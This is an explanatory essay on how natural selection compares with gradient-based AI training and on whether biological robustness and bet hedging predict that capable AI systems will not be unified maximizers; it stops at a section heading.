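# How Natural Selection on Organisms Differs from the Training of AI Systems, and What Biological Robustness Can Show about AI

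## What does the argument from organisms to AI claim?

Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits become more common in a population because their bearers leave more offspring. It has produced organisms that hold more in reserve than they usually need. People have two kidneys and can live with one, and some desert plants keep part of their seed dormant even in a season that suits germination. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems also come from a process that keeps what scores well. Training produces the behavior of a large language model (a system that learns from vast amounts of text to continue it); nobody writes that behavior out line by line. *Implications From the Analogous Relationship Between Evolutionary and Learning Processes* (Leong, Imaizumi and colleagues, 2025) recounts how researchers have compared evolution with learning since the 1950s.

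The comparison between organisms and AI systems can be used to predict what capable AI systems will be like. A *hedged design* gives up some performance in the most common or most rewarded condition to do acceptably in many. A *narrowly optimized design* does best in the conditions it was selected under, at the expense of its performance in others.

1. Organisms are products of strong and prolonged selection.
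2. Many organisms are hedged and not narrowly optimized.
3. Capable AI systems are products of selection too.
4. So capable AI systems will also be hedged, and will not be *unified maximizers*, meaning agents whose choices all serve one consistent ranking of outcomes.

If the argument from organisms to AI worked, it would be reassuring, because many worries about advanced AI concern a unified system that would maximize a slightly wrong ranking of outcomes at the expense of everything else. But an opposite argument starts from much the same premises.

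1. AI systems compete, and so do the companies that build them.
2. A system whose parts pull in different directions wastes effort, and loses to a system whose choices all serve one ranking.
3. Selection keeps the winners.
4. So capable AI systems will tend toward unified maximization.

Both arguments assume that selection is a single process with one characteristic product. The first holds only if the hedging seen in many organisms came from something that AI training shares, but organisms evolved under random mutation, bad weather and small populations as well as selection. The second depends on competition acting on whole systems and lasting long enough to remove the waste.

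### Selection in organisms and in training

*The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) gives three requirements for natural selection, in what *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) calls perhaps the most commonly cited summary. Individuals in a population must differ in body or behavior (variation). Those differences must go with different rates of survival and reproduction (differential fitness). Parents and offspring must resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). While all three hold, the population changes.

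*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) gives a formula for how fast selection spreads a variant through a population. Suppose a fraction *p* of the population carries a variant with a fitness advantage *s*, where fitness is a genotype's expected contribution to the next generation relative to its competitors. When *s* is small, *p* rises by about *s* × *p* × (1 − *p*) each generation. With an advantage of 5 percent, the variant takes a little under 200 generations to go from 1 percent of the population to 99 percent.

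Lewontin's conditions for natural selection can be met without DNA or scarcity. If two bacterial strains grow in a surplus of broth and one divides faster, natural selection is under way. The competitors also need not be whole organisms. Lewontin discusses selection among molecules, chromosomes, cells and populations, and some of these cases are awkward for the argument that competition produces unified systems. Certain gene variants in house mice spread because males with one copy pass them to more than half of their offspring. Animals with two copies die or are sterile, and a small population in which such a variant takes over can go extinct. Here, competition among genes leaves the mice worse off. So someone who expects competition to produce unified AI systems has to say which things are competing, and why selection at that level outweighs selection at other levels.

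Developers train a large language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a stretch of text by assigning probabilities to the possible tokens. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next. It then calculates which small change to each of the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, would have lowered the error, and shifts them all a little in that direction. It repeats this with one small random batch of examples, or minibatch, after another. Laboratories use refined versions of this method, *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD).

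Developers next train the model with reinforcement learning, usually after some training on example conversations. The model now produces whole answers or works through tasks, and each attempt receives a score, called the reward. The score may come from human raters, a second model trained to predict their ratings, or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. The procedure changes the parameters to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. Developers also pick the data and the rewards, abandon some runs and release others. *Training selection* here means the whole process by which a developer's training procedure and choices favor some model parameters and behaviors over others.

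Ordinary training does not literally meet Lewontin's conditions for selection, because it works on one model that has no offspring. Arthur proposes a wider category, cumulative selection, which needs neither a population nor reproduction. A system qualifies if its features vary at random, some of its states last longer than others, and each state is about as persistent as recent ones. For example, guessing a new combination every second on a lock with 23 lettered wheels would take about 10²⁵ years to produce a given phrase, but spinning the wheels while leaving each correct letter in place takes about ten minutes, with a single lock and no copies. Arthur lists neural networks among the examples of cumulative selection, although SGD calculates a direction of improvement, whereas the lock relies on chance. How closely the mathematics of the two processes agrees is a separate question.

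Step 3 of the first argument is therefore true in a loose sense, but that sense implies little. A process that retains what scores well may retain hedged things or narrow things, depending on what it scores and which variants it can reach. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an *If Anyone Builds It* essay that accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes this point about human friendship and honesty. It argues that a second run of evolution from around the jellyfish level would almost certainly not produce the same results, and that a different optimizer makes a repeat even less likely. Current AI systems learn from human text and synthetic challenges, and they never had to find a mate or keep the trust of a band of hunter-gatherers. The essay rejects only loose biological comparisons. That seems right, and it counts against careless versions of both arguments.

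### Three things called robustness

Step 2 has a problem of its own, which is that people use "robust" for at least three properties.

*Mutational robustness* is the degree to which a design keeps working after random changes to its own genes or parameters. Experimenters measure it by damaging the design while keeping its surroundings the same. *Environmental robustness* is the degree to which a design keeps working when its surroundings or inputs change, which experimenters measure without altering the design. *Bet hedging* means accepting lower average success in return for less variable success across generations. It is a property of a lineage and can be invisible in any single member.

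A system can easily have mutational robustness without environmental robustness, or the reverse. An image classifier trained only on cats, an example Leong and colleagues use to show how training data bias a model, might still recognize cats after small changes to all its parameters, but it would be useless on dogs. A carefully written calculator program can handle any input a user types, including nonsense, but it can stop working altogether if one character of its code changes.

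Environmental robustness need not involve hedging either. Lewontin describes test-tube experiments in which Spiegelman and colleagues let strands of RNA copy themselves and selected the faster copiers. One mutant resisted a chemical that inhibits the copying. With the inhibitor, the original RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and the mutant took 2.0. Without it, both doubled in 1.0 minute. The mutant had no measurable disadvantage without the inhibitor, so on the definition above it was simply better. A design is hedged only if its breadth makes it worse at something, and biological examples of toughness often come without any measurement of that loss.

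Bet hedging can protect a lineage whose members are mostly fragile. If one cell in ten thousand is dormant when an antibiotic arrives, nearly all the others may die, and the colony grows back from the dormant one. Organisms can also deal with change by detecting it and responding. *From Genes to Ecosystems in Microbiology* gives the usual reason for preferring one strategy to the other: sensing works well if the response is fast enough, and a standing mixture of types works better if it is too slow.

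For AI, this means that evidence of one property is not evidence of another. An engineer who adds noise to a language model's parameters and finds its answers unchanged has measured mutational robustness. The result doesn't show how the model handles unfamiliar inputs, and it certainly doesn't show whether the model has one goal or several.

### Hedging with a single goal

The conclusion of the first argument is that AI systems will be hedged and will not be unified maximizers. The second claim does not follow from the first.

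Suppose an agent cares only about getting a copy of a document to a distant office by evening. It has two couriers and a choice of two roads. The fast road is open on 90 percent of days and the slow road on 80 percent, and closures on the two roads are independent. If both couriers take the fast road, they succeed or fail together, and the chance of delivery is 90 percent. If they split up, delivery fails only when both roads close, so the chance is 98 percent. The agent therefore splits them. Its choice follows from a single ranking of outcomes and some uncertainty about the world, though an observer who saw it put half its resources into the worse road might think it was cautious or of two minds. We should expect a competent maximizer to keep spare capacity and backup plans when it does not know what will happen.

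The reverse case exists too: narrow behavior without anything much like a goal behind it. Some sparrows and shorebirds build their nests on or near the ground, which helps to hide them from predators, and occasional floods destroy the nests. Leong and colleagues liken these birds to an overfitted model, one that has fitted its training examples so closely that it fails on new ones. The birds' nesting habits suit one set of conditions closely, and it would be odd to infer from this that a sparrow ranks all outcomes consistently. (They are also a plain counterexample to anyone who reads step 2 as saying that organisms in general are hedged.)

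A system can also lack a unified goal for reasons other than hedging. The *If Anyone Builds It* essay describes Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024, as an enormous collection of fairly shallow patterns of behavior with a lot of overlap and coherence among them, though it calls this a wild guess. It adds that the models of 2025 already seemed less shallow. If the guess was right, Llama lacked unity because of how it computed and what it learned, which need not have involved trading peak performance for safety.

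A pattern of choices that no single ranking fits would count against unified maximization. Suppose a system gives up a few resources each time to swap A for B, then B for C, then C for A, with the same information throughout. It ends up where it began with fewer resources, and no consistent ranking of A, B and C explains its choices. Such evidence would come directly from AI behavior, and biological examples such as kidneys and dormant seeds do not supply it.

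### A tuned protein and a dormant cell

Biology has clear cases of narrow optimization. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* makes a set of proteins, the Lac proteins, that let it feed on the sugar lactose. Making them slows growth, but having them speeds growth when lactose is present. Dekel and Alon (2005), in *Optimality and evolutionary tuning of the expression level of a protein*, measured these two effects separately and used the difference to predict the amount of protein that would give the fastest growth at each lactose concentration. They then let populations evolve at different concentrations, and within a few hundred generations the cells were making the predicted amounts.

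A second experiment supports the result but complicates it. Poelwijk, Heyning and colleagues (2011), in *Optimality and evolution of transcriptionally regulated gene expression*, set the signal and the need independently by using one chemical that switches the genes on but provides no food and another that provides food but does not switch them on. Full production with nothing to digest slowed growth by about 0.2 doublings per hour, compared with a basic growth rate of 1.09. In constant environments the cells again evolved to the predicted optimum, in about 200 generations in one setting and more than 600 in another. In environments that alternated between high and low demand, they changed their overall production but did not evolve a new response to each condition. The source of the slowdown is disputed. *Understanding and mathematical modelling of cellular resource allocation in microorganisms*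 cites work that traced most of it to the activity of the protein that carries lactose into the cell, not to the manufacture of the main digestive enzyme. That affects the explanation of the slowdown more than the finding that selection balanced slower growth against the benefit of production.

The standard example on the other side also comes from bacteria. In many populations, a small share of the cells grow slowly or not at all and survive antibiotics that kill their genetically identical neighbors. These cells, called persisters, make up between one in a hundred million and one in a hundred cells in nature. When the drug is gone, they start growing again, and their descendants are as vulnerable to it as the original population was. Kussell, Kishony and colleagues (2005) suggest in *Bacterial Persistence* that persisters may serve as an "insurance policy" for the population, though they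 slow its growth when conditions are good.

Kaldalu, Hauryliuk and Tenson (2016), in *Persisters*, warn that it is extremely difficult to prove that a trait like persistence evolved as a way of hedging bets. The rival view is that persisters are cells in which something has gone wrong. If deadly radiation struck everyone outdoors in a town, they argue, most of the survivors would be the old and sick who had stayed in bed, and nobody would call their illness a strategy. Searches for a mutant that makes no persisters have failed, which is easier to explain if many different faults can produce a persister. Johnson and Levin (2013), in *Pharmacodynamics, Population Dynamics, and the Evolution of Persistence in Staphylococcus aureus*, add that occasional killing favors persister-producing populations only under restrictive conditions, because a rare producer cannot get established without some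 further advantage.

On the other hand, selection can act on the trait. *Evolution of Bacterial Persistence to Antibiotics during a 50,000-Generation Experiment* (Mathé-Hubert, Amia and colleagues, 2022) reports that two or three rounds of antibiotic treatment in the laboratory have raised persister levels 100- to 1,000-fold. *Phenotypic-dependent variability and the emergence of tolerance in bacterial populations* describes a related experiment in which Fridman and colleagues exposed bacteria to a high dose of antibiotic for a fixed period in every cycle. After about ten cycles, the average time that dormant cells took to wake had grown to roughly match the length of the exposure, so the protection had become narrowly tuned to the experiment's timetable.

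Mathé-Hubert and colleagues examined twelve *E. coli* populations that had spent 50,000 generations, about 22 years, in a stable environment without antibiotics. One had evolved a substantially lower level of persisters, at least against one of the two drugs tested, which suggests that the usual level is higher than unavoidable cell faults alone would produce. The other eleven had kept their persisters, which is unexpected if persisters reduce a population's growth and their only benefit is surviving antibiotics. The experiment does not show why they kept them. Perhaps the daily cycle of feeding and starvation still favored some dormancy, or perhaps persisters reduced growth very little.

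Each explanation of the persisters would have a different implication for AI. If unpredictable antibiotics produced them, one should look for unpredictable changes in what training rewards. If they are faulty cells, their survival is not evidence about whether selection favors caution. If they last because they are only a small burden on the population, one should find out whether training penalizes capacity that a model rarely uses. For every biological example, one should likewise ask which feature of selection produced the robustness and whether training has that feature.

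## How far are natural selection and gradient descent the same process?

Under restrictive assumptions, natural selection moves a population, on average, in the same direction as a step of gradient descent. The mathematics is sound, but people often read too much into it. The result covers only the average direction of one small step, and two processes can move in the same average direction at that step but still produce different designs.

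### From random mutations to a direction

Write θ for the whole list of a model's parameters and *L* for its average error on all the training data. The gradient of *L*, written ∇*L*, is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. Each slope gives the rate at which the error would rise if that parameter alone increased slightly. Calculating the slopes on all the data would be slow, so SGD averages them over a random minibatch to get an estimate, *g*. The update is:

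new θ = old θ − η × *g*

The learning rate η is a small positive number that the developer chooses, and the minus sign is there because the gradient points toward higher error. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true gradient on average over many random minibatches, although the estimate from a single minibatch usually differs from it. To compare this with biology, Arthur sets fitness *F* equal to −*L*, so that lowering the error is the same as raising fitness.

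Natural selection doesn't calculate a slope. A mutant bacterium just divides faster or slower than its neighbors, but a simple model shows how this can still give evolution a direction. In the model, a lineage has one parent at a time, which divides into a perfect copy of itself and a mutant. One of the two becomes the next parent. If they are equally fit, each has an even chance, and the mutant's chance rises with its fitness advantage.

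Suppose a genome consists of two numbers. Raising the first by one unit adds 3 to fitness and raising the second by one unit adds 1, so the gradient of fitness is (3, 1). Each mutation adds or subtracts 0.01 from one of the numbers, and all four possibilities are equally likely. The mutant wins with a probability of one half plus its fitness advantage.

| Mutation | Change in fitness | Chance that the mutant wins |
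|---|---|---|
| First number up | +0.03 | 53% |
| First number down | −0.03 | 47% |
| Second number up | +0.01 | 51% |
| Second number down | −0.01 | 49% |

Each mutation occurs in a quarter of the rounds, so the first number changes on average by ¼ × (0.53 − 0.47) × 0.01, or 0.00015 per round, and the second by 0.00005. The ratio is 3 to 1, the same as in the gradient. Harmful mutants win slightly less than half their contests and helpful ones slightly more than half, and the difference between these rates is proportional to the slope.

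The same reasoning works with any number of parameters. A small enough mutation *m* changes fitness by *m* · ∇*F*, which means multiplying the change in each parameter by its slope and adding up the results. For small advantages, the mutant's chance of winning is about ½ + *k*(*m* · ∇*F*), where *k* measures the strength of selection. Now pair each mutation with its exact opposite, which is equally likely. The two halves cancel, and the average movement from the pair is *k*(*m* · ∇*F*)*m*. Some of this movement is sideways to the gradient. But if mutations favor no direction, every mutation that leans to one side has a mirror image that leans to the other, and the sideways parts cancel too. What remains is:

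average step = *k* × σ² × ∇*F*

Here σ² is the variance of the mutations in each parameter. The average SGD step is η × ∇*F*, so *k*σ² corresponds to the learning rate η.

The two-offspring model rests on six assumptions.

1. The fitness function is fixed. A genome has the same fitness at all times and whatever its competitors are like.
2. The genome is a list of continuous numbers, and the list never gets longer or shorter.
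3. Mutations are equally likely in every direction.
4. Mutations are infinitesimally small, so only the slope affects who wins.
5. The population is one parent or its two offspring.
6. There is no recombination: offspring never combine genes from different parents.

None of these conditions is fully true of organisms, but the last two can be replaced with weaker ones. A large population behaves like the model if mutations are so rare that each one spreads to every member or disappears before the next arises. The mutant's chance of winning then becomes its chance of spreading to everyone. Many mutations can also circulate at once, provided that recombination eventually mixes them through the whole population. In that case, the population can't split into separate species, and fitness must still be fixed and mutations tiny.

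### Tests with neural networks

*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2021) derives a similar result for neural networks. Its procedure mutates a single network by adding random noise with variance σ² to every parameter. It keeps any change that does not raise the error, and keeps a change that raises the error by Δ with probability e^(−βΔ), so a higher β means it accepts fewer increases in error. For very small mutations, the network follows gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, plus random noise that is equally strong in all directions. If the procedure rejects every increase in error, the average step still points downhill, but its length no longer depends on the steepness of the slope.

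They tested the strict version on a network with 90 parameters that had to reproduce a sine wave. Single evolutionary runs fluctuated around the path that gradient descent took, but the average of 1,000 runs stayed close to it, with some discrepancy in the largest parameters. Larger mutations made single runs deviate further, and the mathematics implies that the match fails altogether if mutations are large enough. Because a species evolves only once, its history is comparable to a single run, not to the average.

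Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, proved a theorem about a greedier procedure. It generates *N* random changes to the current parameters, none longer than a set limit, scores each one on the same minibatch, and adopts the best. If the error surface is smooth and the gradient is not zero, then in the limit of small steps, the expected distance between the parameters this procedure adopts and those SGD would adopt falls to zero as *N* grows (convergence in mean).

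The proof uses the fact that a tiny patch of a smooth surface is nearly a tilted plane, where the best point within a given distance lies straight along the slope. An SGD step of that length lands on that point. The more random changes the procedure tries, the closer the best of them comes to it. The procedure is based on a model by the geneticists Gillespie and Orr, in which selection is strong and mutations are rare enough that each succeeds or fails on its own.

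A theorem that assumes unlimited tries may have little bearing on a realistic number of them. Kucharavy and colleagues give a formula for the chance that a random direction lies within a chosen angle of the gradient, and they consider landing within even 30 degrees unrealistic above 100 dimensions. At 100 dimensions, the formula puts the chance of landing within 30 degrees at about one in 10³¹.

Yet their procedure worked with only 20 tries per step. It trained a network with 9,854 parameters to read handwritten digits, and accuracy passed 60 percent after 800 steps, compared with about 10 percent for guessing. They attribute this to the variation in SGD's steps. From the same starting point, different minibatches of four images produced steps that were most often about 80 degrees apart, which is nearly perpendicular. Many different steps can therefore be useful, and a random search only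 has to land near one of them.

That explanation is plausible, but it supports a weaker claim than the theorem does. With 20 tries, the procedure takes a helpful step, but not necessarily one close to the step SGD would take. Combining many tries gives a better estimate of the gradient. Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017), in *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, used an evolution strategy, which scores many noisy copies of a model and moves the parameters toward the better ones. It reached 99 percent accuracy on the same digit task, and a stand-in based on SGD accurately predicted how it would perform with different numbers of copies.

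### Selection can only use the variation it has

Mutations in these models favor no direction, but real populations vary much more in some traits than in others. Otwinowski and LaMont (2019), in *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection*, set out the consequence for a population whose traits follow a normal distribution:

rate of change of the average traits = Σ × ∇*F*

Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each trait varies and which traits vary together. Multiplying the ordinary gradient by Σ gives the *natural gradient*, the direction of steepest improvement when distance is measured relative to the population's spread.

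Suppose a bird population varies a lot in beak depth (variance 1) and very little in beak length (variance 0.01). An extra unit of depth would add 1 to fitness, and an extra unit of length would add 10, so the ordinary gradient favors length by ten to one. But selection changes each trait at a rate equal to its variance times its effect on fitness. Depth changes at 1 × 1 = 1 and length at 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, so the population changes ten times faster in depth. If birds with deeper beaks also tend to have longer legs, selection for depth will lengthen the legs too, even if long legs are a slight disadvantage. If all the birds are identical, selection changes nothing because there is no variation to act on.

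Selection also uses up the variation it depends on. In Otwinowski and LaMont's model of a population near a fitness peak, variation shrinks most in the directions where fitness falls off most sharply. For a while this helps, because the population's spread comes to reflect the shape of the peak. The change in average traits then approaches a step of Newton's method, which uses curvature as well as slope to estimate where the peak is. But strong selection soon leaves few variants, and the change no longer approximates a Newton step. Mutation and recombination have to supply new variants.

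SGD needs no such supply. It calculates a slope for every parameter, including those that have never varied. Developers do often rescale the slopes, however. Adam, a widely used refinement of SGD, adjusts the step for each parameter according to the recent history of its gradients. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) describes a general law that covers both cases, which Frank derived in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025):

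change in parameters = *M* × *f* + *b* + ξ

The force *f* is the push toward improvement, the metric *M* sets how much that push is scaled in each direction, *b* is a bias and ξ is noise. For natural selection on normally distributed traits, *M* is their covariance matrix, while for plain SGD it is a single learning rate for all parameters.

The law is useful for locating differences but much less useful for predicting what AI systems will be like, because it also covers Newton's method and Bayesian updating, the revision of probabilities in light of evidence. *Direct From Darwin* also points out that the procedure Kucharavy and colleagues analyzed cannot reproduce Adam or natural gradient descent, because it does not track a changing covariance matrix. Their theorem therefore matches selection to plain SGD, while laboratories mostly train large models with refined forms of it.

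### Is "equivalence" too strong a word?

People sometimes conclude from the two-offspring model that natural selection is mathematically equivalent to SGD. One objection is that the noise is different. SGD's noise comes from the choice of examples. Suppose two parameters each have an average gradient of zero over all the data, but examples in French push both up and all other examples push both down. A minibatch with more French than usual raises both, and one with less lowers both, so the two always move together. In the two-offspring model, fitness is flat in both directions, so a mutant's changes to these parameters don't affect whether it wins, and the two drift independently.

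The objection also concerns step size. Plain SGD multiplies the gradient by a learning rate that does not depend on steepness. The general form of the two-offspring model requires only that fitter mutants win more often, which leaves the relation between steepness and step size open. The rate was constant in the derivation above because the chance of winning was assumed to rise in proportion to a small advantage. Whitelam and colleagues' results also depend on the rule of selection, with a constant learning rate under their probabilistic rule but not under their strict one. This part of the objection can therefore be answered by adding an assumption about the rule of selection.

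A defender of the model can reply that neither difference is important. Practical training methods also alter the step size, and they are still considered forms of gradient descent. To address the difference in noise, one could add a range of environments to the model and draw one at random in each round, as SGD draws examples. The model would then also produce correlated changes, which geneticists find in real organisms. On this view, natural selection belongs to a broad family of noisy gradient methods, and calling it "SGD" is imprecise but harmless.

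Almost any search that tests only tiny changes and treats all directions alike will follow the gradient on average, because only the slope can give it a direction. The agreement between natural selection and SGD on this point follows from those two assumptions and does not imply that they agree on anything else. If they were truly equivalent, we could apply any finding about SGD to natural selection without checking the details.

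The objection seems right about the word, though the model's result about direction stands. The noise can also affect where training ends up. *The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018) reports that SGD's noise is closely related to the curvature of the error surface. This noise moves the parameters out of sharp minima much faster than noise equal in all directions would, and toward flat minima, where the error stays low if the parameters change slightly. Whitelam and colleagues' mutations produce noise equal in all directions, so replacing one process with the other could change the result. It is less clear how often this would happen, since Kucharavy and colleagues cite work in which noise improved training and its exact distribution mattered little.

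### What guessing costs

Random mutation is a very inefficient way to follow a gradient when there are many parameters. If a mutation has length 1 in *n* dimensions, the squares of its components add up to 1. All directions are equally likely, so the component along the gradient has an average square of 1/*n* and a typical size of about 1/√*n*. This component is also the cosine of the angle between the mutation and the gradient, which is 1 for perfect alignment and 0 for a right angle.

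The typical cosine between a random step and the gradient is 0.1 with 100 parameters, 0.01 with 10,000, and about 0.00003 with a billion, which corresponds to an angle of 89.998 degrees. In a billion-parameter model, a small random step is as likely to lose as to gain, and the change is typically only about one thirty-thousandth of what a step of the same length along the gradient would gain.

Averaging over many mutations brings the step closer to the gradient, but slowly. If a procedure tries *k* random mutations and adds them up, each weighted by its effect on fitness, the cosine of the angle between the combined step and the gradient is roughly √(*k*/(*n* + *k*)). To get within 45 degrees of the gradient, *k* has to be about as large as *n*, so the billion-parameter model would need about a billion trials for one step. SGD instead uses a backward pass, which starts from the error in the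 model's output and works back through the calculation that produced it, applying the chain rule of calculus at each stage. One pass gives the slope for every parameter and takes about as much computation as running the model a few times.

The comparison can exaggerate the handicap, because sideways movement is not always harmful. Otwinowski and LaMont show that the expected loss of fitness from a random mutation depends roughly on the number of directions in which fitness falls sharply. If there are only a few thousand such directions out of a billion, a mutation can be much larger before its sideways part does serious damage, and a larger mutation also moves further along the gradient. Natural populations also test many mutants at once.

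### Why speed does not decide the design

Gradient training would not necessarily produce narrower designs than mutation and selection, even if it were millions of times more efficient. If a fitness function has one peak and both processes climb it, they arrive at the same design, though mutation and selection take longer. Blind mutation was enough to tune Dekel and Alon's *E. coli* to the predicted amount of Lac protein, so slow search did not prevent fine tuning.

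If there are many peaks, the result depends on where the search starts and how far it can jump. *Stability of equilibria in discrete-time modified-gradient systems and the multivariate breeder's equation* (2026) analyzes a population whose next average is the fitness-weighted average of its current members. When the population's variance is large, its average can jump across the valley between two peaks. With the same fitness function, a population with less variance could stay at the peak nearest its starting point. The learning rate raises a similar issue in training. Kucharavy and colleagues cite findings that large learning rates are critical for SGD to produce models that do well on new data, but the conditions of their theorem exclude such large steps.

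Some organisms may carry unnecessary reserves because selection has been too weak, or has not had enough time, to remove them. A more efficient process would leave fewer of these. The *E. coli* persisters that lasted without antibiotics may be an example, if keeping them reduced fitness only slightly. But other reserves exist because their benefits outweigh their drawbacks, and an efficient search should find those sooner. Efficiency brings a system closer to whatever its objective favors, which may be a design that keeps reserves for varied conditions or one specialized for a few.

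### The assumptions that matter for hedging

The most important of the six assumptions is that the fitness function is fixed. In the two-offspring model, a genome has the same fitness in every generation, so the model excludes environmental changes such as droughts and exposure to antibiotics. A lineage gains nothing from bet hedging when fitness never varies, so bet hedging would not evolve under the proof's assumptions, and the proof gives no reason to expect it from AI training. Whether training objectives vary as natural environments do is a separate question.

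The assumption that mutations are infinitesimal is also doubtful. Some real mutations disable a whole gene, and selection then depends on how well the organism works without it, which can't be determined from the slope at a single point. Small and large changes also have different effects in neural networks. Wherever the gradient is not zero, about half of all infinitesimal changes are improvements. When Kucharavy and colleagues made large random changes, about half were improvements in an untrained network, but all were harmful once the network had reached its optimum. A process that constantly makes large changes might favor designs that tolerate them.

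With a population of one or two, the model also can't represent separated groups, coexisting types, or how genetic drift depends on population size. Leaving out recombination removes the pressure on genes to work well in many combinations. The model also assumes that mutations are symmetric, so it leaves out the fact that some designs are much easier to reach than others. By comparison, treating the genome as continuous seems fairly harmless here, because small discrete changes can still move a population toward higher fitness.

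## Does mutation make organisms robust in a way that gradient training does not?

When genes are copied with errors, selection can favor organisms that tolerate damage to their own genes, even if they reproduce more slowly. Gradient training lacks this pressure because computers copy a model's parameters almost exactly. But trained networks often tolerate random changes to their parameters too. Some of that tolerance comes from noise in training, and some may come from the number of ways a large network can do a task. The argument from organisms to AI also depends on whether this tolerance carries over to unfamiliar surroundings, and the evidence that it does is weak.

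### Why copying errors favor robust types

A lineage grows quickly only if its mutants do well too. Suppose that every mutation is either harmless or lethal. Let *w* be the rate at which a type replicates, *U* the average number of new mutations per copy, and ν the share of mutations that are harmless. If mutations strike independently, the number of lethal ones in a copy follows a Poisson distribution with an average of *U*(1 − ν), and the chance of having none is exp(−*U*(1 − ν)). The lineage therefore grows at this rate:

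growth = *w* × exp(−*U*(1 − ν))

*Evolution of mutational robustness* (Wilke and Adami, 2003) uses a model of this form. For example, a fast, fragile type could have *w* = 1.5 and ν = 0.2, and a slow, robust type could have *w* = 1.0 and ν = 0.7. The rates are relative, so a value below 1 does not mean that a lineage is dying out.

| Mutations per copy (*U*) | Growth of the fast, fragile type | Growth of the slow, robust type |
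|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.01 | 0.86 |
| 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

The two types grow equally fast when 1.5 = exp(0.5*U*), which gives *U* = ln(1.5)/0.5, or about 0.81. Above that rate the robust type wins, although it replicates a third more slowly.

The result depends on the types having different values of ν. If neither type had any harmless mutations, both growth rates would shrink by the same factor, exp(−*U*), and the faster type would always win. In 1966, Kimura and Maruyama derived a well-known result by assuming that the fastest type has no harmless mutations. According to Wilke and Adami, population geneticists thought for over 30 years that this 1966 result had solved the problem in general.

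The mutation rate matters just as much. At *U* = 0.01, the robust type's advantage in surviving mutation is only 0.5 percent, so a fragile rival that replicates 1 percent faster beats it. RNA viruses acquire roughly one mutation per genome in each generation, but *Different rates of spontaneous mutation of chloroplastic and nuclear viroids* (López-Carrasco, Ballesteros et al., 2017) notes that mutation rates vary by orders of magnitude and are higher for simpler genomes. The same difference in robustness can therefore determine which virus wins but have little effect on competition between bacteria.

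Real mutations also do partial damage. Biologists often picture a landscape in which each location is a genotype and height is fitness. On a tall, narrow peak, most mutants land on the steep slopes, while on a low, broad one they stay near the top. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) gives a formula for the growth of a population on a bell-shaped peak. Suppose that ten traits affect fitness, and that one peak has a height of 1.5 while another has a height of 1 but is three times as wide. When the typical mutation in each trait is a tenth of the narrow peak's width, the formula gives growth of 0.91 on the tall peak and 0.85 on the broad one. When mutations are twice as large, the population on the broad peak grows faster, at 0.72 compared with 0.55 on the tall one.

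Biologists call this reversal "survival of the flattest". *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* (2011) points out that the name can mislead, because the flat type wins by being fitter. When mutations are frequent, robustness is a component of fitness, just as replication speed is.

### Digital organisms and a real virus

Wilke, Wang and colleagues (2001), in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates*, tested the prediction on computer programs that copy themselves with errors and compete for resources. They derived a pair of populations from each of 40 ancestors and let both evolve in the same environment, but with a mutation rate four times as high in one as in the other. In 12 pairs, the main genotype from the low-mutation population replicated more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. They then had these 12 pairs compete at a range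 of mutation rates. In every pair, the winner switched from the faster type to the slower one as the rate rose. Wilke and Adami add that in two of the pairs, the faster type replicated more than ten times as fast as the slower one when there were no mutations.

Wilke and Adami did not know what made the slow programs robust. Extra length is not necessary, since digital organisms become more robust even when their genomes cannot grow. Wilke and Adami suspected that evolution had rewritten the programs to tolerate faults better, which can mean adding redundancy and losing highly optimized functions. If so, the programs were hedged designs that gave up speed so that many mutated versions would still work. This tradeoff may be avoidable, however. *Reducing Epistasis and Pleiotropy Can Avoid the Survival of the Flattest Tragedy* (2024) found in simulations that populations could stay on a high,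 narrow fitness peak if their genes interacted less and each affected fewer traits.

A real virus behaves similarly. Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues (2007), in *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses*, grew two populations of vesicular stomatitis virus for about 100 generations in the same conditions. Population A contained the fittest variants but also many very unfit ones, while most variants in population B had intermediate fitness. A won when the two competed under normal conditions, but B won when the researchers added 5-fluorouracil, a chemical that causes mutations, at doses above about 30 micrograms per milliliter. A second mutagen also shifted the competition toward B.

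They measured robustness separately by taking 24 lineages of each type through repeated bottlenecks, which let harmful mutations build up. The average harmful mutation lowered fitness by an estimated 0.443 in A and 0.061 in B, on a logarithmic scale. This is stronger evidence of robustness than the competition alone, because B might have won the competition by resisting the chemical. *On the possible role of robustness in the evolution of infectious diseases* (2010) describes the same reversal in viroids, tiny RNA pathogens of plants, when researchers used ultraviolet light to raise the mutation rate.

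In both cases, the robust type needed an artificially high mutation rate to outcompete the less robust one. Sanjuán and colleagues say that RNA viruses are generally very sensitive to mutation, even though they mutate often. Their genomes are compact and have little redundancy, and their populations are so large that selection efficiently removes damaged copies and preserves the unmutated genotype. In small populations, where chance has more influence, the robust type can take over at lower mutation rates, according to *Critical Mutation Rate has an Exponential Dependence on Population Size* (2017). So a high mutation rate makes robustness more valuable but doesn't guarantee that it will evolve.

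### What takes the place of mutation in training

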